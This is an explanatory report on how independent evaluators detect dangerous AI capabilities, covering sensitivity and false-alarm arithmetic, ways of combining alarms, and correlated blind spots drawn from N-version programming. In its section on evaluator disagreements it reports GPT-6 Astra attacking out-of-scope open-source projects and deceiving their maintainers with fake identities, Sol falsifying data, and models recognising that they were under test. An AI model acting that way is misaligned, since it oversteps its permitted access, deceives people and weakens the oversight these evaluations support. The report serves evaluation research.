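# Layered independent detection of dangerous AI capabilities, and the gaps between evaluators

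## What dangerous-capability tests detect and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The capability counts as dangerous whether or not the model ever uses it. An evaluator is any body that runs such tests, whether the model's developer, a government institute, another company or a nonprofit. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments use them to anticipate what AI will be able to do. No single test detects every dangerous capability, and evaluators differ in what they are good at detecting, so it matters how well they cover each other's gaps.

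Cybersecurity tests commonly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each challenge tests one skill in isolation. To get closer to a real attack, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

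AISI cautioned that the result applies to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access, because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. Scores were also still rising at AISI's computation limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so three in ten is probably a lower bound.

Biological capabilities are harder to test, because evaluators can't safely make a weapon to find out whether a model helps. They use stand-ins and, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, then have to check with domain experts that the stand-ins are good ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests the nonprofit ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous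 questions. On World-Class Bio, a set of open questions about things that only a handful of specialists know, the model scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor. SecureBio's scientists also questioned it at length and gave it practical tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that described it.

In one of those jobs, which bears directly on misuse, the model had to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. A variant without trained-in refusals found a known way around one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. The version intended for release refused the task, so an evaluator with access only to that version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to do it.

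Benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) do not show whether a novice can get expert help from a model and use it in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) therefore used a randomised trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. AISI considers such human studies too time-consuming to cover every danger, so most evidence comes from benchmarks.

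These tests measure what a model can do. Measuring its propensity, or how inclined it is to do those things, requires a different test. AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the network, whereas a propensity test would give the model an unrelated job, leave an opening for an attack, and record whether it attacked anyway. A capability score can reflect both properties, because a model that is able but unwilling to do a task still fails it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes experiments in which systems with similar capabilities performed differently because of traits such as risk aversion. Some developers report the two properties separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, has virology scores in one part and a test of honesty in another.

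Propensity is harder to establish than capability, since a model that behaves well in test settings may not do so in others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The 2023 proposal

The idea of using capability tests as an early warning dates to 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed it. By the paper's own account, very few tests at the time addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. The term "early warning" comes from Shevlane's summary for Google DeepMind, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), which says that developers must identify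 new capabilities and risks as early as possible.

Under the scheme, a developer planning a large training run first tests weaker models, including small experimental ones, to try to forecast what the large one will be able to do. During the run it tests at regular intervals, and bad enough results should delay or pause the run. Before release, outside researchers and external auditors add their own tests to the developer's. Testing continues after release because users find new uses for models and developers update them. Under the scheme's deliberately harsh rule, a model counts as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong.

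Shevlane and colleagues also listed reasons the warning might not come. Some capabilities appear only at larger scale, so testers cannot find them in the weaker models. Others go unnoticed in a model that people have already examined. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and the ecosystem of outside evaluators under-developed.

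### How a test can be right or wrong

A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Someone still has to turn these conditions into tests by deciding which score on which simulated network counts as meeting them.

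The score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training an evaluator uses to bring out the most a model can do. In its early account of the work, AISI listed the main methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, further training on similar tasks, breaking through safeguards, and wrapping the model in software ("scaffolding") that lets it browse the internet or manage files. AISI acknowledged that it was still far from eliciting what a motivated attacker could. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluator, observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with them.

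Weak elicitation tends to make a model look less dangerous than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case. But an evaluator that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later scores will overestimate the model's capabilities, so AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

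A null result, where a test finds no dangerous capability, may mean that the capability is absent or that the test missed it. In AISI's first round of testing, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which centres on industrial control equipment. AISI warned at the time that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully without a new model release.

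Two probabilities describe how well an evaluator performs. Sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm when the dangerous capability is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the capability is absent.

| | Evaluator raises an alarm | Evaluator raises no alarm (null result) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present | Correct alarm (probability: sensitivity) | Miss (1 − sensitivity) |
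| Capability absent | False alarm (probability: false-alarm rate) | Correct all-clear (1 − false-alarm rate) |

An evaluator knows whether its test raised an alarm, but not whether the model has the dangerous capability. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm reduces misses but increases false alarms, so sensitivity alone is a poor guide to how strongly an alarm indicates the capability. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the test's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. A ratio of 8 means that an alarm is eight times as likely when the capability is present as when it is absent.

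The table leaves out time. Detection lag is the time, or the growth in capability, between the crossing of a threshold and its detection. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a simple model of it. They put danger on a single scale, place tests at various points along it, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous the AI system is. The estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. In the simplest case the tests detect at a constant rate *k* per unit of danger. (The paper calls this rate "test sensitivity", but it is not the probability in the table.) When the AI system stands *d* units above the threshold, the probability that the tests have still missed the crossing is

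$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-kd}$$

With *k* = 1, that comes to 37% at one unit past the threshold, 14% at two units and 5% at three. Doubling *k* lowers the figure at one unit to 14%.

Only tests whose difficulty lies between the threshold and the system's true level affect the result of this formula. An evaluator whose tests are all easier than the threshold will never detect that the system has crossed it, however many tests it runs. Similarly, AISI expects that its own simulated networks will soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, because they have no defenders. The single scale is a heavy simplification, since skill at virology and skill at hacking need not rise together. Bova and colleagues accept that estimating their model's inputs accurately will usually be hard.

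### Who runs the tests

The field is small. The evaluators that come up most often are these:

- Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models, with the deepest access, and make the release decision.
- The UK's AISI is a government body that tests models before and after release, for misuse in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, for the ability to act autonomously, and for the strength of safeguards.
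- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work on national-security risks inside the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put its total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, on realistic autonomous tasks, in the words of *FUSE* (2026).
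- Apollo Research looks chiefly for deception and scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people overseeing it.
- SecureBio tests biological knowledge and skills, and the safeguards around them.
- Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack.

Developers take part in CAISI's tests voluntarily, and as of May 2026 the center had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These bodies' coverage is uneven, and their findings are hard to combine. *FUSE* describes existing tests as tied to one vendor, limited to one capability, or published as separate measurements that nobody can merge into a single profile of a model.

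### Two meanings of "independent"

When evaluators call themselves independent, they usually mean institutional independence, which concerns who pays them, who controls their access to the model, and who decides what they publish. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, chooses its own methods, and gives developers no power to redact unfavourable findings, but it still depends on developers for access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model but gave it four, while under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose remedies borrowed from older kinds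 of auditing, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

In the other, statistical sense, two evaluators are independent if, when a dangerous capability is present, the chance that one misses it doesn't depend on whether the other does. If each has a sensitivity of 80%, two independent evaluators will both miss 4% of dangerous capabilities. If the second instead misses every capability the first misses, both will miss 20%, and the second evaluator will add no detections.

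Evaluators can be institutionally independent and still make correlated errors. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes a developer's assessment of its own model using the Virology Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, used the same two tests on GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests omit a skill that matters for making a virus, separate funding and management will not reveal the gap. Two teams that use different methods might make less similar mistakes than two organizations that use the same tests, even if both teams answer to the same chief executive.

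A coverage gap is a danger, model, language or period of use that no evaluator tests. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. If no other evaluator tested those systems, that was a coverage gap. Once someone notices such a gap, a new test can fill it. A shared blind spot is a danger that several evaluators test for and all miss for the same reason. It is harder to notice because their null results look like agreement, and another evaluator with the same methods only adds another null result.

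People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether adding evaluators improves early warning. The most hopeful expect several evaluators with different sensitivities to catch a capability sooner than any one of them could. More sceptical people think shared blind spots cancel much of that gain. Others would rather have a few evaluators with deep access inside the developer than many working from outside. Some would not rely on test results for early warning at all, however many evaluators produce them.

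## The case for several evaluators with different sensitivities

On the hopeful view, evaluators are worth adding because they have different weaknesses. If one is strong exactly where another is weak, two evaluators with sensitivities of 60% and 50% could in principle detect every dangerous capability between them, which is more than they would detect if their errors were statistically independent.

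### What outside evaluators add

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, assigns outside evaluators three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's work. An outside evaluator can rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or review the reasoning from the results to a safety claim. According to the Forum, each check misses some problems. A design review will not reveal that the developer ran a well-designed test badly. Rerunning the test might, but it takes so much time and computation that evaluators usually do it only for surprising, safety-critical or borderline results. Evaluators who review the reasoning can catch a claim that goes beyond its evidence, but without hands-on testing they are poor at finding new ways to misuse a model.

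The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, includes a rerun of this kind. The model scored 55.8% when OpenAI gave it SecureBio's virology questions, and 57.8% when SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test itself. The scores are as close as could be expected, given that the two organisations treat refusals differently, so a serious mistake in running the test now looks unlikely.

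Robustness means testing a safety claim with methods that the outside evaluator chooses. The Forum argues that when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods, the conclusions deserve more confidence, and when they don't, someone has found a risk that the developer's methods missed. SecureBio's test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, which it also ran on Astra, is an example, and OpenAI lists no similar test among its own biology tests. A version of Astra without trained-in refusals produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks for both the strategy and the evasion. SecureBio's experts doubted that the method in that answer was efficient or reliable, so its practical value to an attacker is uncertain.

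Supplementation means lending a developer expertise or staff that it lacks. This is most useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may not have the information to write a realistic test.

The Forum, which represents the companies under test, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work that developers may arrange "where appropriate". It suggests that checking the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, with independent methods added as a model gets close. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it lets the developer's own tests determine how much outside testing a model gets. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the extra evaluators may never be called in.

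Brundage and colleagues argue that the layers should cover more than the model, because risk also comes from a company's computing hardware and decision-making, and a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. They propose subcontracting and consortia of auditors because few organisations have expertise in all these areas, and they would make the field as a whole responsible for complete coverage. They would also layer audits over time. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance in periodic deep reviews, look again after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true.

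The paper sorts audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. The lowest level corresponds to current best practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Three ways to combine alarms

The Forum does not quantify the benefit of a second or third evaluator, but a small example can illustrate it. Suppose three evaluators test the same model for the same capability, and their errors are statistically independent.

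| Evaluator | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 |

None of them is impressive alone. How well they do together depends on how many alarms it takes before anyone acts.

Under an any-alarm rule, one alarm is enough. The group misses a dangerous capability only if all three evaluators miss it, so its sensitivity is

$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.88$$

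It stays quiet about a harmless model only if all three stay quiet, so its false-alarm rate is

$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8) = 0.316$$

Under a majority rule, at least two must raise an alarm. That can happen in four ways: A and B alone, A and C alone, B and C alone, or all three. Adding up their probabilities when the capability is present gives

$$0.18 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.50$$

and when it is absent

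$$0.004 + 0.009 + 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.033$$

Under a unanimity rule, all three must raise an alarm. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001.

To see what these rates mean in practice, imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the capability.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models missed (of 100) | Harmless models flagged (of 900) |
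|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 88% | 31.6% | 12 | 284 |
| Two of three | 50% | 3.3% | 50 | 30 |
| All three | 12% | 0.1% | 88 | 1 |
| Evaluator A alone | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 |

The main case for layering is in the first row, where three mediocre evaluators together detect 88% of dangerous capabilities. This figure assumes that their misses are independent. If they tended to miss the same capabilities, it would fall towards the 60% that A detects alone.

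The majority rule raises fewer false alarms than A would alone, but it misses more dangerous models. It also wastes information by counting every vote equally. It ignores an alarm from A alone, which has a likelihood ratio of 5, yet acts on alarms from B and C without A, which have a ratio of only 4.2. A better rule would give more weight to the evaluators with better records, but that requires knowing their sensitivities and false-alarm rates, which nobody has measured well for AI evaluators.

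### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The best rule in the table depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from the majority rule to the any-alarm rule catches 38 more dangerous models and flags about 255 more harmless ones, or 6.7 extra false alarms for each extra detection. The move is worthwhile if a miss is more than 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. Unanimity makes sense only if a miss is less than about three quarters as harmful as a false alarm, which is hard to imagine for a capability that could cause mass harm.

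More generally, let *p* be the share of models that have the capability. Compare a more sensitive rule with a less sensitive one, and write Δ*s* for the difference between their sensitivities and Δ*f* for the difference between their false-alarm rates. The more sensitive rule is the better choice when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta s}$$

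This condition is harder to meet when the capability is rarer, because there are more harmless models to flag by mistake. If 1% of models have the capability instead of 10%, a miss has to be about 74 times as bad as a false alarm before the any-alarm rule beats the majority rule.

A ratio of 74 is still modest if a miss could lead to tens of thousands of deaths, the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Limiting a few risky uses during an investigation does little harm, but shelving a company's main product does much more. The formula also leaves out how false alarms affect the response to later warnings. In the example with 1,000 models, fewer than one in four any-alarm warnings is correct. A developer that keeps getting warnings like that will probably start to discount them, which would leave even the correct ones with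 little value.

The same arithmetic shows why "more evaluators" is too crude a goal: a weak evaluator can add many false alarms for few extra detections. Under the any-alarm rule, A and B together detect 80% of dangerous capabilities with a false-alarm rate of 14.5%. Adding C catches 8 more dangerous models but wrongly flags 154 more harmless ones, about 19 false alarms per extra detection. C might still be worth having if its tests covered a level of danger that the others leave out.

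### Screening followed by confirmation

Running the tests in sequence can also limit false alarms. In medical screening, a cheap test picks out people who may have a disease, and a more accurate and expensive one then checks only those people. For AI, the stages could be an automated benchmark, then testing by experts, then a trial with human participants. A model goes on to the next stage only if the previous one raised an alarm.

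Take a screening benchmark with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, followed by expert testing with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If their errors are independent, both stages raise an alarm with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

when the capability is present, and

$$0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$$

when it is absent.

Among the same 1,000 models, the benchmark flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 harmless ones. The experts examine only those 365 models. They confirm 76 of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 13 or 14 of the harmless ones, so about 85% of final alarms are correct. If the experts tested all 1,000 models, they would catch only four more dangerous ones, at nearly three times the expense.

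The benchmark misses 5 dangerous models, and the experts then clear another 19 that it had caught, so most of the loss happens at the second stage. Adding a human trial with a sensitivity of 0.8 would lower the combined sensitivity to 61%. Every confirming stage can remove false alarms, but it can also remove correct ones, and it can't recover models that an earlier stage missed.

A model that fails the benchmark screen and then passes expert testing may therefore still be dangerous. In the example, 19 of the 276 such models are dangerous, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all models before any testing and less than 1% of those that passed the benchmark. A developer that drops all precautions after a reassuring second test is treating these models as if they were as safe as the ones that passed the benchmark.

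OpenAI's biology testing of Astra avoids some of this problem by acting on the screening results. To judge whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions, each with a cut-off based on experts' scores. Astra exceeded the cut-off on three, and OpenAI then applied its safeguards for "High" capability as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion.

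OpenAI also scores these tests in a way that favours sensitivity. Because a model may refuse a question it could have answered, OpenAI computes a second score in which every refusal counts as a success. On one set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the cut-off of 80%. Without the adjustment, Astra would have exceeded two cut-offs instead of three.

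But this makes it harder to tell models apart. OpenAI suspects that two of the four sets are now saturated, meaning that new models do so well on them that the scores give little information. A screen that flags every new model will never miss a dangerous one, but only the confirming stage can then separate the dangerous models from the rest.

### A human trial as the confirming stage

The novice trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is what a final confirming stage might look like. When the trial began, leading models already outscored experts on several biology benchmarks.

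The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models. From June to August 2025 they worked alone in a real laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

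The five tasks together simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type widely used as a laboratory tool. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

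But the trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. In the terms of the screening example, the trial had low sensitivity to a doubling.

Other measures suggested some benefit. Cell culture succeeded for 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data, and estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Overall, the trial suggests that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but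 a modest one is quite possible.

The study also suggested some reasons why benchmark scores had not carried over. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

None of this shows that later models are safe. A better model might not give wrong sequences or bad reagent advice, and users learn too. The researchers published their results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol that June and Astra in September, and Astra's score on the Virology Capabilities Test was the highest that SecureBio had recorded. A null result from a slow confirming test applies only to the models that people used in it. Extending it to a newer model would require showing that the newer model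 is no more helpful in the laboratory, which would take another trial.

### When evaluators found different things

The arithmetic depends on evaluators catching things that others miss. There are cases of this, but the public record often does not show who found what first.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a proof-of-concept attack by outside testers that worked about half the time. The case concerned the security of OpenAI's products, not a dangerous capability, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The lesson drawn from it was that testers should combine ordinary software flaws with weaknesses specific to AI. In the same period, UK AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with non-public access and roughly weekly meetings with the company. That access helped it find failures that an ordinary attacker would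 have had more trouble reproducing.

Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. The exercise mainly tested propensities, such as how readily a model goes along with a harmful request, and the models had already been released, so it provides little evidence about early warning of dangerous capabilities. It is also unclear which findings were new to the model's developer.

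The evaluators disagreed most about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from its alignment tests as a whole that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

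To tempt Astra, AISI instead simulated a difficult cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked external software projects that were not part of its task, writing malicious code for them and inventing fake identities to deceive their developers. When AISI more explicitly prohibited internet use, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

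OpenAI disclosed both its own result and AISI's in its system card of 3 September. Socket, a software security company, objected in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement had left out the outside findings. The card doesn't make clear which organisation ran its test first, or whether OpenAI knew of the behaviour before AISI reported it.

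On 28 September AISI published its own account, which added a comparison with older models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. So Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much less safe in AISI's. It is unclear why AISI's figure for Astra rose from 12% to 29.2%, and the two figures should not be treated as repeat measurements of the same thing.

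Both organisations may be right about what they measured. A model can learn to leave a planted flag alone and still attack an open-source project that seems to offer a way to finish its task. OpenAI's test covered only two planted services, which limits what it shows about other tasks. AISI's result is also limited, because Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, AISI's result is partly a false alarm.

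A third evaluator, Apollo Research, also found Astra better behaved than Sol. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo put little weight on the low rate because it had three days to test and Astra's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. Two of the three evaluators' results favoured Astra, but the evaluators tested for different kinds of misbehaviour, so following the majority would have hidden the most worrying result.

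In tests of hacking ability, the developer, OpenAI, found more than the outside evaluator, Irregular. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used, hardened web browser. It broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release 12 hours later. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had given the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular reported working without public internet access, so differences in elicitation may explain part of the gap. OpenAI rated the model Critical. If that rating had required Irregular to observe a successful attack on a hardened target too, the requirement would not have been met.

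In December, three months after Astra's release, AISI published results from tests on a hardened simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed, whereas Sol failed every time. A typical success took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. The network had automated defences but no human defenders, AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's rating better than Irregular's null result on hardened targets does.

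## The case that shared blind spots cancel much of the gain

The claim that three mediocre evaluators detect 88% of dangerous capabilities comes from multiplying their miss rates, which is only correct if their misses are statistically independent. Sceptics of layering think the misses rarely are. Evaluators tend to have similar ideas of how an attack would go, and four developers use biology tests from the same supplier, so when one evaluator misses a capability, the others are more likely to miss it too.

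### How shared misses change the arithmetic

If evaluators A and B have miss rates $m_A$ and $m_B$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \text{Cov}(A, B)$$

where Cov(*A*, *B*) is the covariance of their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the evaluators tend to miss the same capabilities, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For two evaluators that each miss 20% of dangerous capabilities, the covariance can be as high as 0.16, when they miss exactly the same ones.

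The three evaluators in the earlier example had sensitivities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose that 20% of dangerous capabilities are invisible to all three, perhaps because they all rely on written questions and some capabilities only become apparent in a laboratory. Each evaluator's overall sensitivity stays the same, so its own record gives no hint of the problem. To reach 60% overall, A must detect 75% of the visible capabilities. B must detect 62.5% of them, and C 50%. If their misses among the visible capabilities are independent, the probability that at least one evaluator raises an alarm is

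$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 0.375 \times 0.5) = 0.7625$$

or about 76%. Out of 100 dangerous models, the group now misses 24 instead of 12, and 20 of those are in the blind spot.

Adding more evaluators like C, with the same blind spot, gives these results under the any-alarm rule:

| Group | Detection if misses are independent | Detection with the blind spot | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
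| A, B and C | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| One more like C | 93% | 78% | 45% |
| Three more like C | 97% | 79.5% | 65% |
| Seven more like C | 99.7% | just under 80% | 86% |

Adding evaluators cannot raise the detection rate above 80%, but each one adds its own false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the fourth evaluator catches about two more of them and wrongly flags about 123 more harmless models.

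Shared misses do the most harm under the any-alarm rule, which is the rule that made layering look so effective. With the same blind spot, detection rises from 50% to 55% under the two-of-three rule and from 12% to 19% under unanimity, because evaluators that miss the same capabilities also tend to detect the same ones.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem in N-version programming. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. If the versions failed independently, imperfect programs could together make a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

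Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th version.

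Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

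The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Bishop suggests in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the task may have been close to a worst case. The program combined many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition affected the output only when all the others were false. This happened on the same inputs for every version, so unrelated errors showed up together.

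Tests of AI models can miss capabilities in a similar way. Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of AISI's Cooling Tower network, so the test could not measure any skill the model might have had at industrial attacks. A second evaluator whose network began with similar IT sections would probably have missed the same skill, even if the rest of its test were different.

### Why separate work does not make errors independent

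Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when their authors share nothing. Give each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), which is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If *X* is an input chosen at random, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail on it is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta(X))$$

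If the two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual rate is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, because when one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Assuming independence can greatly understate the joint failure rate, even when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which occurs 99% of the time and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring that, as if two programs failed independently, gives a joint failure rate of 0.0000336, but the correct rate is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

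For AI tests, dangerous capabilities take the place of inputs and evaluators take the place of programs. A blind spot that every evaluator shares is a set of capabilities with a difficulty of 1. If some capabilities are merely harder to elicit than others, evaluators will still tend to miss the same ones, even if they have never communicated.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how the failure rate changes as versions are added. For one hypothetical but plausible spread of difficulty, a system needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. For some other spreads, the failure rate levelled off or even started to rise again, because a majority vote makes failure more likely on any input that most programmers get wrong.

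All this assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

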